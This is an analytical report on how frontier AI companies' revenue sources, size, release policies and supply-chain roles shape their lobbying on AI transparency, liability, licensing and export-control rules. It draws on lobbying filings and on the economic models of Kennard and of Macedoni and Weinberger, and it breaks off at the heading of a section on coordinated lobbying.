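# How frontier AI developers' economic position shapes their regulatory lobbying

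## The companies, the rules at issue and the ways they lobby

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Governments in the United States and Europe have proposed or passed laws on how these companies test, release and sell their models, and the companies lobby to influence those laws. They often disagree. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in the Illinois legislature in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's preferred bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for certain extreme disasters, while Anthropic's would have required them to publish safety plans and report incidents.

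A company's stance is the side it takes on a specific rule, which it may express through letters, testimony, registered positions or spending. Its economic position consists of its revenue sources, its size, whether it releases its models openly, its place in the supply chain, its dependence on outside capital, and what a rule would cost it compared with its rivals. Whether economic position predicts stance matters to anyone weighing the companies' advice. Legislators rely on developers for technical knowledge, and critics of that reliance warn of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry rather than the public.

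### The companies

Nine organisations recur in these disputes. Eight build AI models, though Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. The ninth, Andreessen Horowitz, is a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups. The table distinguishes open-weight models from closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

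| Organisation | Main revenue source | Models | Standalone or diversified | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions to ChatGPT and paid access to its models | Mostly closed | Standalone | Buyer |
| Anthropic | Paid access to its Claude models, largely from businesses | Closed | Standalone | Buyer |
| Google | Advertising, with a fast-growing cloud business | Closed at the top of the range, some smaller open-weight models | Diversified | Supplier; designs its own chips |
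| Microsoft | Business software and cloud services | Mostly closed, some small open-weight models; also sells access to other developers' models | Diversified | Supplier; buys chips |
| Meta | Advertising | Both | Diversified | Buyer of chips; runs its own data centres |
| xAI | Subscriptions, and advertising on the social network X | Closed, with some older models open-weight | Part of Elon Musk's SpaceX group | Buyer of chips; runs its own data centres |
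| Nvidia | Chips for data centres | Open-weight | Diversified across chips, networking and software | Supplier |
| Mistral (France) | Contracts with businesses and governments | Both | Standalone | Mostly a buyer |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Fees and gains on its investments | None of its own | Spread across many start-ups | Neither |

For OpenAI and Anthropic the model is the product, so a rule that delays a release also delays income. Both companies also need to keep investors confident. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion and Anthropic one of up to $1.5 trillion.

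Meta earns almost all of its revenue from advertising. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for July to September 2026, of which $63.1 billion came from advertising, according to Sostav's *Рост рекламных доходов крупнейших технологических платформ замедлился*, a Russian report on the advertising market. Google sold $63.35 billion of search advertising in the same quarter. Its cloud business, which rents out computing power and access to models, took in $30.7 billion, about double the figure of a year earlier. A law that delayed AI releases would disrupt both companies' plans but leave most of their current income alone. Both still have strong reasons to care about such a law. Meta's capital spending that quarter, $34.9 billion, exceeded the $32.8 billion in cash that its operations generated, and much of that investment depends on AI paying off.

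The companies also differ in their position in the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the others. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power to customers including competing developers, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral mostly buy or rent it. A ban on selling advanced chips to China reduces chip sellers' revenue, but it does not directly harm American buyers and may weaken their Chinese rivals.

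A rule that holds developers responsible for what users do with a model is harder for an open developer to satisfy, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once copies are in circulation. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. The "models" column simplifies release policies considerably, since several companies release some models openly and keep others closed, and Meta has changed its policy over time.

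### The rules

Compliance cost is what a company must spend or give up to obey a rule. It is fixed if it does not grow with the company's output and variable if it does. Fixed costs are a heavier burden on small companies. If a safety report takes five people to write, their salaries take up a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its competitors more, which economists call raising rivals' costs.

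Transparency laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to get approval before release. The cost is mainly staff time for writing, updating and reporting, and is largely fixed. Developers also have to disclose some information they would rather keep private. SB3261, the Illinois bill that Anthropic supported, is a transparency bill. According to Munis, it would require developers to post a public safety and child protection plan on their websites. The bill would also create a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people.

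An audit rule goes further by requiring an outside examiner to check whether a developer does what it promised in its plan. The developer pays the auditor, gives up staff time and lets outsiders into confidential systems. Companies have accepted a voluntary version. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to internal controls, board oversight and external audits, as Infobae reported. The pact has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

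Under a licensing rule, a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a model. The developer loses income while it waits, and loses all of the model's income if the regulator refuses. The United States has no general licensing system for AI models, but two developers faced something similar in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June and the company's models went offline. It also reports that the government delayed the rollout of OpenAI's latest model.

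Liability rules determine who pays when a model causes harm. The costs to developers are damages, legal fees and insurance, which are largely variable because they tend to grow with the number of people who use the model. The bill that OpenAI supported in Illinois would have removed part of these costs by exempting frontier developers from liability for causing death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

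Export controls cost companies sales by restricting what they may sell abroad. Nvidia is the clearest case. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ban on selling its most advanced chips to China had cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in revenue. Until recently these controls concerned chips far more than models, but the action against Anthropic showed that they could be applied to a developer too.

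Preemption means that a federal law or order blocks or overrides state laws on the same matter. By itself it costs a developer nothing and saves it the expense of complying with many different state laws, so how much a company gains depends on the federal rule, if any, that replaces them. A company that says it favours "a national standard" may therefore support a strict state bill and still want a federal law to replace it, or it may oppose every state bill and want nothing to replace them.

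Much of the lobbying concerns other subjects, including copyright, children's safety online, the electricity that data centres use and government contracts. Joseph Hoefer, who heads AI work at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told the Financial Times that AI companies face separate problems with export control, infrastructure, procurement and liability at once, and that "no single playbook covers that" (quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026). Some lobbying concerns decisions about one company rather than general rules. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told the same newspaper that written policy often amounts to letters to one company (reported in Greek in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026). When a developer lobbies hard to get its own model released, that is little evidence of which laws it would like for everyone.

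### The channels

Direct lobbying of the US federal government is the best-documented kind. A company that employs lobbyists must register and report each quarter its total lobbying spending, the subjects it raised, and the chambers of Congress and agencies it contacted. Six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) had 307 lobbyists between them in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than one for every two members of Congress, according to *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) by Issue One, an American group that campaigns for political reform. Thirty of those lobbyists worked for outside firms that represented two or more of the six. The companies could share plans through these firms, but big lobbying firms serve many clients, so a shared firm is weak evidence of a shared plan.

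Trade associations let member companies pool money and expertise for lobbying, and support a position without putting their own names to it. An outsider who reads an association's letter usually cannot tell which members pressed for it and which merely went along. Some joint bodies do not lobby, or say they do not. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy. That autumn, Axios noted, citing Reuters, that the group did not plan to lobby.

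Consultation responses are written answers to a government's request for comment on a proposed policy. They are cheap to produce and attract little press, but they are among the best evidence of a company's position because the company has to set out what it wants in its own words. In March 2025, for instance, OpenAI proposed relief from regulation in return for collaboration with the US government. Consultation responses may be becoming more important. PYMNTS argued in July 2026 that AI regulation was advancing through committees and comment periods instead of a single sweeping federal rule.

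Companies and their executives can also try to influence lawmakers through election spending. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The most prominent in this field, Leading the Future, generally opposes AI regulation. It had raised over $100 million by November 2025 from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and others, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Meta started two super PACs of its own. Super PACs must name their donors, but the names can mislead, because a donation from Brockman is direct evidence of his own position and only indirect evidence of OpenAI's.

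Some nonprofit organisations can run political advertising without naming their donors. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal AI law that would preempt state laws. When a group does not name its donors, researchers may never learn which company paid for its advertising.

Records of lobbying outside Washington are sparser. The federal figures leave out lobbying in state capitals, where much American AI safety legislation has begun. In Brussels, the European institutions publish officials' meetings with lobbyists. Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, summarises a Financial Times analysis of meetings and spending that found American companies well ahead. Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with officials of the European Parliament and Commission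 than any individual European company, according to that summary.

### What the companies spend in Washington

Lobbying by AI companies is recent. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. Andreessen Horowitz reported $120,000 for that quarter in its first filing, and Meta spent $5.1 million. Since then, the AI developers have multiplied their lobbying budgets, while the largest technology companies have continued to spend heavily. The table gives the most recent quarterly figures for six companies.

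| Company | Federal lobbying | Quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July to September |
| Google | $3.57 million | April to June |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | April to June |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July to September |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July to September |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July to September |

The Meta figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), the Google and Microsoft figures from Axios, and the other three from Infobae's account of the filings. Google's and Microsoft's spending changes little from quarter to quarter. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (UA.News), citing The Verge, reported that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021.

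These sums are small relative to the size of the companies. Meta's $5.9 million was roughly one dollar for every $11,000 of its revenue that quarter. Almost any of these companies could afford to spend ten times as much, so the cost of lobbying does little to explain why some lobby more than others.

The spending figures in the table are not exactly comparable, Infobae warned, because Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying while OpenAI and Anthropic used the lobbying law's. The tax definition includes some activity that the lobbying law leaves out, such as lobbying state legislatures and appealing to the general public. Nvidia's $40,000 lead over Anthropic could easily be due to this difference.

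Estimates of the total also differ. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Washington watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the three companies' combined spending for July to September at about $7.5 million, but their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributed the gap to the two accounting methods, but a difference in method between the companies seems unlikely to add $1.7 million to the sum of their own reports. POGO may have added the separate reports that outside lobbying firms file, which would count some money twice. The growth rate is more reliable than the total, since POGO found a rise of 23% on the previous quarter and the filings show a rise of about 25%.

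Lobbying totals for the larger companies are also inconsistent. As Munis noted, Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube, so the group's total depends on which ones a researcher includes. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia spent $4.9 million in all of 2025, while Infobae reports $6 million. Figures from different counts should not be combined in one time series.

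Not all of the money is spent on AI. Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure in the second quarter as well as on AI transparency, and the company does not have to disclose how it divided its spending among them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* tried to isolate the AI part by adding up what lobbying firms earned from work related to AI. The total for 2025 was almost $130 million, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders. That figure covers every kind of client with an interest in AI, so it reflects the overall level of AI lobbying more than what frontier developers do.

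### Why spending cannot settle the question

Lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but rarely the position it took. For July to September 2026, Anthropic listed export controls in a bill called the AI Overwatch Act, along with AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act and the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centre developers pay the centres' electricity costs. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with one another. Nvidia listed competition policy, quantum computing and export controls. Anthropic and Nvidia spent almost the same amount on lobbying and both listed export controls, but Anthropic has argued publicly for tight controls on advanced chips and Nvidia has argued against them.

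As the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) noted, a subject listed in these filings does not establish whether a company supported or opposed a measure, and a declared expense does not show that the company got what it wanted. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." He was referring to campaign donations as well as lobbying, but the lobbying disclosures cannot support his claim, and POGO added that some of the companies favour more oversight. Companies may also lobby for their own interests without opposing any rule. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying had been as much about winning government support for the industry as about deterring regulation.

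Testing why companies take the sides they do requires identifying their stances on particular rules from their letters, testimony and consultation responses, and treating lobbying spending as a sign of how much they care. There are three competing explanations for those stances. The structural explanation is that economic position predicts stance, so similar companies lobby alike without agreeing to. The coordination explanation is that companies lobby alike because they agree on a shared political aim or jointly pay for one. The third is that stances follow from leaders' sincere beliefs about AI, or from political circumstances such as who holds office, regardless of what the company sells.

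## The case that market position decides a company's stance

The structural explanation starts from a rule's effect on a company's profits. The company has to spend money to comply, but the rule also burdens its competitors. If some of them raise their prices or leave the market, their customers may switch to the company. It should therefore support the rule if it gains more from its competitors' trouble than it spends on compliance, and oppose it if it gains less.

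The idea is old in economics. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), a standard reference, argues that industries turn regulation to their own advantage, especially by using it to keep newcomers out. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) applies similar reasoning to competition among companies already in the market.

The American tobacco law of 2009, for example, imposed testing, reporting and advertising restrictions on every cigarette maker. According to the economists Macedoni and Weinberger, the market leader, Philip Morris, was the law's loudest supporter, while the smaller R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought it hardest. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-known brand.

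### A model with two companies

Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), used climate policy to work out when a company should support a rule that raises its own costs. In 2009 the aluminium producer Alcoa supported a US bill to cap carbon emissions, even though smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity and foreign producers supplied about 60% of the primary aluminium used in the US. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power. But its competitor Noranda opposed the bill. Noranda had a single smelter, in Missouri, and bought power from a utility that generated its electricity almost entirely from coal.

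In Kennard's model two firms, i and j, sell an identical product. The more they sell, the lower the price:

price = α − qᵢ − qⱼ

Here qᵢ and qⱼ are the two firms' outputs, and α is the price at which customers stop buying. A policymaker chooses how strict the rule is, r, and complying adds r/Fᵢ to the cost of each unit firm i makes. F measures how well prepared a firm is for the rule, so a firm with twice the F has half the compliance cost per unit. The model leaves out all other production costs.

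Firm i's profit is its output times its margin, or qᵢ(α − qᵢ − qⱼ − r/Fᵢ). Taking firm j's output as given, firm i earns the most by producing (α − qⱼ − r/Fᵢ)/2. Firm j reasons in the same way, and solving the two equations together gives:

qᵢ = (α + rγᵢ)/3, where γᵢ = 1/Fⱼ − 2/Fᵢ

Firm i's margin on each unit comes out equal to its output, so its profit is the square of its output:

profit of firm i = (α + rγᵢ)²/9

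Strictness enters this formula only through the product rγᵢ, so a stricter rule raises firm i's profit if γᵢ is positive and lowers it if γᵢ is negative. For γᵢ to be positive, Fᵢ must be greater than 2Fⱼ, which means that firm i gains from a stricter rule only if its compliance cost per unit is less than half its rival's.

The rule reduces the two firms' combined output, which raises the price by one third of the sum of their unit compliance costs. Firm i gains if this increase exceeds its own unit compliance cost, which requires that cost to be less than half of firm j's.

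The table shows an example with α = 10 and Fⱼ = 1. The first column has no rule (r = 0), and the other two have a rule of strictness r = 2.

| | No rule | Rule, Fᵢ = 4 | Rule, Fᵢ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost per unit, firm i | 0 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Compliance cost per unit, firm j | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Price | 3.33 | 4.17 | 4.44 |
| Output of firm i | 3.33 | 3.67 | 3.11 |
| Output of firm j | 3.33 | 2.17 | 2.44 |
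| Profit of firm i | 11.11 | 13.44 | 9.68 |
| Profit of firm j | 11.11 | 4.69 | 5.98 |

With Fᵢ = 4, firm i's profit rises from 11.11 to 13.44, so it should lobby for the rule. With Fᵢ = 1.5, its profit falls to 9.68. Firm i is still better prepared than its rival, and its market share grows from 50% to 56%, but the extra share does not make up for the direct cost. The fact that a rule burdens a company's competitors more than the company itself is therefore not enough to explain the company's support, because the advantage must be large enough to outweigh its own direct cost.

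The structural explanation also predicts heavier lobbying from a rule's opponents than from its supporters, because, unless the difference in preparation is extreme, the losing firms lose more profit than the winning firms gain. In the example, when Fᵢ = 4, firm i gains 2.33 from the rule and firm j loses 6.42, so firm j would pay nearly three times as much to stop the rule as firm i would pay to get it. The two firms' combined profit falls from 22.22 to 18.14.

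### More companies, newcomers and foreign rivals

AI has more than two developers, which makes support for stricter rules easier to explain. The appendices to *The Enemy of My Enemy* extend the two-firm result to N firms. A firm gains from a stricter rule if its unit compliance cost is below (N − 1)/N times the average of its rivals' costs. This fraction is one half with two firms, as before, two thirds with three and four fifths with five, so a firm needs a smaller cost advantage when it has more rivals. With a very large number of firms, a firm gains if its costs are clearly below its rivals' average.

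Several firms can also gain at once, which was impossible with two. Suppose that five AI developers compete and a rule makes each of them responsible for what users do with its models. Three keep their models closed and can comply at a cost of 1 per user. Two release open-weight models and face a cost of 3 per user. For each closed developer, the rivals' average cost is 2, and four fifths of that is 1.6. Its own cost of 1 is lower, so all three closed developers gain, while both open developers lose. Each closed developer therefore has its own reason to support the law. The three may argue for it in much the same words without having coordinated, though an observer might conclude that they had made a pact.

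The prospect of new competitors can lead more established firms to support a rule. Kennard's appendices cover the case where new firms must pay a one-off cost to enter the market before they know how well they will cope with the rule. A strict enough rule can make them expect to lose money by entering. An established firm that would otherwise oppose the rule may then support making it strict enough to keep newcomers out, because avoiding a potential competitor is worth more to it than the slightly higher compliance cost. This is close to Stigler's idea, and it is the version of the argument that most worries start-ups. It holds only if newcomers expect compliance to be costly for them compared with established firms.

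Rivals outside the rule make covered firms less likely to gain from it, because they bear none of its costs and take customers from the firms that do. If a rule covers only M of the N firms in a market, the fraction that a covered firm must stay below to gain falls to (M − 1)/N. In the example with five developers, the three closed ones would still gain if two foreign developers outside the rule joined the market. With three foreign developers they would break even, and with four they would lose and should oppose the rule. This model supports a developer's argument that a safety law will hand the market to China, provided that Chinese AI models compete for the same customers and escape the law. The argument is much weaker against laws that apply to any company selling in a territory, wherever it is based.

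Kennard's model also includes a policymaker who has a preferred level of regulation but values contributions, and each firm offers more money for levels of regulation that suit it better. As the policymaker's preferred level approaches zero, the supporting firm's contribution falls to zero, because that firm cannot win. The opposing firm keeps paying to make sure the supporter does not try. If lobbying has any fixed cost, the supporter does not lobby at all. Kennard gives the example of the George W. Bush administration, which was hostile to climate rules and heard almost exclusively from companies that opposed them. A company's silence under a government that dislikes regulation is therefore weak evidence about which rules the company would prefer.

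These results assume that the firms sell the same product, so a customer who leaves one goes to another. AI models are only partly interchangeable. A business that has built its software around one developer's model may find switching expensive, and would then keep using that model even if a rule raised its price. The less directly two developers compete, the less either gains when a rule raises the other's costs, and the closer each comes to opposing any rule that raises its own.

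### When every company faces the same bill

In Kennard's account, firms disagree over regulation because complying costs some of them more than others. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) showed that firms can disagree even when complying costs them all the same amount.

Their model has a very large number of firms, each selling its own version of a product. The more productive firms sell more. Every firm pays a fixed cost to be in the market, and the least productive firms earn just enough to cover it. When a rule raises the fixed cost, those firms close and their customers spread out among the survivors. Each survivor's earnings rise in proportion to its existing sales, but the extra cost is the same for everyone, so big firms gain and small ones lose.

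Suppose a rule doubles the fixed cost from 1 to 2. If the model's parameters for how easily customers switch and how unequal the firms are both equal 2, half the firms close and each survivor's earnings before the fixed cost rise by about 41%. A firm whose earnings rise from 10 to 14.1 sees its profit grow from 9 to 12.1. A firm whose earnings rise from 2 to 2.8 sees its profit fall from 1 to 0.8. A firm that used to earn 1.2 would now earn 1.7, which doesn't cover the fixed cost, so it closes. When every firm has the same fixed cost, Macedoni and Weinberger's condition implies that a firm gains from a small increase in it if and only if its sales are above the average for firms in the market.

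In the same model, large firms gain more from such rules in concentrated industries and in industries where fixed costs are already high. Frontier AI has both features. Macedoni and Weinberger also considered adjustment costs. Even a very large firm should oppose a rule that would force it to rebuild plants it has already spent heavily on.

The two models appear to contradict each other on per-unit costs. In Kennard's model, one firm may lobby for a rule that raises unit costs, while in Macedoni and Weinberger's, no firm has a reason to support such a rule. Macedoni and Weinberger assume that the rule raises every firm's unit cost by the same percentage. All firms then raise their prices by that percentage, so no customer has a reason to switch and profits don't change. Kennard assumes that unit costs rise by different amounts, so customers do switch. If her two firms were equally prepared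 for the rule, both would oppose it, because customers in her model buy less when prices rise.

Macedoni and Weinberger present their result slightly inconsistently on this point. Their formal model implies that firms are indifferent to a uniform per-unit cost, but they write in a summary for general readers that firms of all sizes will resist one. The summary is probably more realistic, since the model holds customers' total spending constant.

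Together, the models cover most of the rules at issue in AI. The cost of a transparency law is largely fixed, so Macedoni and Weinberger's model applies and size should matter most. The cost of liability grows with use and differs between open and closed developers, so Kennard's model applies. Neither fits perfectly. In Macedoni and Weinberger's model, a fixed cost benefits large firms only by driving small ones out, and a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power won't leave the market because it has to hire a few people to write safety reports. If a transparency law does drive anyone out, it will be much smaller companies, and only if the law applies to them. A bill that exempts small developers therefore removes the gain that is supposed to lead large ones to support it.

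Kennard similarly found in her own model that reducing the less prepared firm's costs can lead to weaker regulation, because the better prepared firm then has less reason to lobby for it. Legislators who soften a bill to please its opponents may therefore lose some of its supporters.

### Evidence from other industries

Kennard tested her argument on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, the bill that Alcoa supported. It would have created a national cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed the bill in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate. Kennard estimated that at least about a third of the companies that lobbied on the bill supported it, and the supporters included many electric utilities. After the House vote, manufacturers' share prices fell on average relative to the market,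 but in many industries a minority of companies' share prices rose, so investors expected some companies to profit from the bill.

She counted a company as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. She estimated the bill's cost to a company's competitors using the share of them based in areas with coal reserves and, separately, the share in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity. Companies with a larger share of competitors in coal areas were more likely to support the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure raised the probability of support by about 70%, from a base rate of only 0.8% to roughly 1.4%.

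A company's own location had no statistically significant effect on its stance, which fits the model badly. Kennard reads this as a sign that relative costs matter more than absolute ones, but in her formula a firm's own cost counts twice as much as its rival's, so a company in a coal area should have been clearly less likely to support the bill. Measurement error may explain this result. She located companies by their headquarters, but about 15% of the 100 she checked produced nothing nearby. Such errors matter more for a single company than for an average over many competitors. Kennard also cautions that her estimates are correlations.

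The cap-and-trade case is also imperfect evidence that companies lobby alike without agreeing to. The House bill was modelled directly on a draft by the US Climate Action Partnership, an industry group that Alcoa had helped to found and that included BP, Duke Energy and Caterpillar. Economic position may well explain which companies joined, but the members were then coordinating. Companies were also more likely to support the bill if it gave their industry free permits. Kennard still found an effect of competitors' costs after taking the permits into account.

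A case from Colorado comes closer to isolating the effect of economic position, because the same company changed sides. Xcel Energy, the state's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. It then discovered that the requirement was far harder on its main competitors, which ran older gas plants, than on Xcel. In 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement. Nothing in Kennard's account suggests that its managers' opinions about the climate changed in those three years. However, this is only one company, and Kennard chose it because it illustrates her argument.

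The 2026 version of *Lobbying for Regulations*, by Macedoni and Weinberger, covers many more kinds of regulation, including environmental, labour, food safety and intellectual property rules. It uses more than 20,000 US lobbying reports. Most lobbying reports do not state a position, and the two economists classified a sample by hand and trained software to classify the rest. They report that the software was 86–87% accurate. Among companies with the same amount of capital, those at the 75th percentile of sales are 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than those at the 25th. The link is stronger in concentrated industries and in industries where compliance costs are mainly fixed, as the model implies.

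Macedoni and Weinberger also tested whether large companies might support regulation in order to shape a rule's details through lobbying, advertise the quality of their products, or gain a reputation for responsibility. They measured these motives by lobbying expenditure, research spending, and ratings for environmental and social conduct. Accounting for these motives did not remove the link between company size and support for regulation. Companies with a lot of physical capital, heavy debt and equipment that is hard to reuse tended to oppose regulation. Where regulation increased, more businesses closed, almost all of them small, although Macedoni and Weinberger note that this does not prove regulation caused the closures.

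The 12-point figure deserves some caution. The 2024 draft, which used more than 30,000 reports and software that was 81–86% accurate, found that a company with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support regulation. The draft did not hold capital constant, which probably explains some of the difference, since larger companies tend to have more capital and companies with more capital tend to oppose regulation. Both versions found that larger companies were more supportive, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its magnitude.

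The draft also gives reasons to doubt the classification. About 79% of the reports to which human readers assigned a clear position supported stricter rules, compared with about 97% of the reports the software classified. It is hard to believe that American companies support stricter regulation 97% of the time. The draft says ExxonMobil favoured tougher rules in every case where its position could be determined, whereas Kennard describes a company that denied the threat of climate change until 2014. Both statements could be true, since the reports cover many subjects besides climate. But companies choose what to write in these reports, and they may be more willing to record support than opposition. If large companies are more careful about their public image than small ones, that could explain some of the link between size and support.

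*Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023) tested a different claim, that when a few companies dominate an industry, a few companies also dominate its lobbying. It found no strong relationship in almost a million federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2017. If anything, concentrated industries had slightly less concentrated lobbying. Only about 39% of the 100 biggest companies by revenue were also among the 100 biggest spenders on lobbying, and companies spent a smaller share of their revenue on lobbying as they grew.

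McCarty and Shahshahani measured how much companies spent, not which side they took, so this does not contradict Macedoni and Weinberger. A dominant company could support a rule without spending much on it. But their findings count against the cruder structural explanation that the largest companies get the laws they want because they can outspend everyone else. McCarty and Shahshahani also found that companies in concentrated industries did not devote more of their revenue to lobbying, which casts doubt on the common assumption that political cooperation is easier with few competitors.

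The evidence offers reasonable initial support for the structural explanation. Companies in the same industry often disagree about regulation, and differences in cost and size partly predict how they divide. But the effects are modest or uncertain, and most companies' stances remain unexplained.

### Predictions for AI developers

The explanation is worth testing on AI only if it rules something out. The table lists the explanation's predictions for five features of a company's economic position, along with observations that would count against each prediction. The predictions compare companies with one another, so even if a rule is so expensive that every developer opposes it, some should oppose it more than others.

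| Feature | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger developers favour transparency and audit rules more than smaller ones when the rules cover everyone. The difference shrinks or disappears when small developers are exempt. | Smaller developers support such rules and larger ones oppose them |
| Dependence on model sales | Standalone developers oppose licensing more strongly than diversified ones. | OpenAI and Anthropic accept licensing more readily than Google, Microsoft and Meta |
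| Release policy | Open developers oppose liability for users' actions more strongly than closed ones. | Closed developers fight such liability as hard as open ones, or harder |
| Place in the supply chain | Chip sellers oppose export controls on chips. American developers that only buy chips support the controls or stay neutral. | Developers with no chip sales campaign against the controls |
| Existing safety practice | Developers that already publish safety plans favour laws requiring them, and lose interest as rivals adopt the same practice. | Developers with published plans oppose such laws, or those without plans support them |

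The riskiest prediction comes from company size. A fixed cost is a smaller burden for Google than for Anthropic, so on size alone Google should be keener on a transparency law. Similarly, each additional state law brings its own fixed costs, which a start-up with customers in every state will feel more than Microsoft does, so small developers covered by those laws should be the most eager for preemption. Macedoni and Weinberger's finding about capital works against the prediction from size for the largest companies, which have put enormous sums into data centres. The finding deserves more weight for rules that would make that equipment less useful, such as a limit on the computing power a developer may use for training, than for rules that would not, such as those about safety plans.

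Licensing would hurt developers mainly by delaying them, and delay hurts standalone developers most. The diversified companies would lose less and might even gain customers. They should still dislike licensing, but less than standalone developers do.

The prediction about release policy rests partly on the fact that liability costs open developers more, because they cannot recall their models. Open-weight models also limit what closed developers can charge, because customers can run them without paying the developer. A rule that discourages open release therefore both burdens a closed developer's competitors and eases the pressure on its prices. Companies that release both open and closed models, such as Meta and Mistral, should object less to such rules as more of their income comes from closed models. If a company closes its models and continues to lobby exactly as it did before, the explanation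 is incomplete.

In Kennard's model, firms outside a rule, such as foreign competitors, always profit when it becomes stricter, because only their rivals pay. American developers that buy chips are in that position under a ban on selling chips to China. They bear almost no direct cost, while their Chinese competitors have to manage with worse hardware. Nvidia, which sells the chips, bears an enormous direct cost and has argued against the controls. Its opposition is a weak test of whether market position decides a company's stance, because it was easy to predict. A stronger test is whether the developers that buy chips all support the controls, or at least avoid opposing them.

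Existing safety practice is the hardest of the five features to use as evidence for the structural explanation. A developer that already publishes safety plans and tests its models for dangerous capabilities has a high F in Kennard's terms, and a law that requires these things costs it little. However, its leaders may have started publishing plans because they were worried about AI, and may support the law for the same reason. In that case, the belief explanation would predict the company's support equally well. A company might also invest in safety intending to lobby for a requirement later.

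A company's behavior after its rivals catch up can help distinguish these explanations. Kennard's appendices show that competitors may invest in preparing for a rule partly to take away the leader's reason to lobby for it. If all frontier developers publish similar plans, a law requiring them gives nobody an advantage, so a company that supported it for competitive reasons should lose interest, while one that supported it out of conviction should continue to do so. Support for rules that go beyond what any developer currently does is also informative, because the company would be accepting a cost without an obvious head start.

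### Why position has to come first

All of these tests depend on measuring a company's economic position before looking at its stance, because almost any stance can be explained economically afterward. An analyst can say that a large developer supports a safety bill to burden its competitors, or that it opposes the same bill to avoid the expense. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that the developer's economic position predicted its stance.

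Kennard's model can easily be made to fit any stance after the fact, because nobody can observe F directly. An analyst who sees a company support a rule can conclude that its F must be more than twice its rival's, and one who sees it oppose the rule can conclude the opposite. The formula will then agree with the data every time, so the data can't test it. Kennard avoided this problem in her own test by estimating competitors' costs from the location of coal reserves, which companies' lobbying on the bill could not have affected.

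AI has nothing as convenient as coal, but several relevant facts are on record before a bill appears. Financial reports show where a company's revenue comes from. The date and licence of each model show whether it was open at the time. Published safety plans show what a developer was already doing, although a plan published a month before a hearing is less useful than one published two years earlier. The text of the bill determines which companies it covers and whether its costs are mostly fixed. An analyst can use these facts to rank the developers by how much they stand to gain or lose, and only then look up what each told the legislature.

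A large company's size suggests it would support a broad safety law, but if it releases open-weight models, that suggests it would oppose one. An analyst could decide in advance which should count for more, for example by estimating what the company would spend on reports and what it might pay in damages. Without such an estimate, the structural explanation makes no prediction about that company, and neither its support nor its opposition should count as a successful prediction.

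## The case that companies act together to shape the rules

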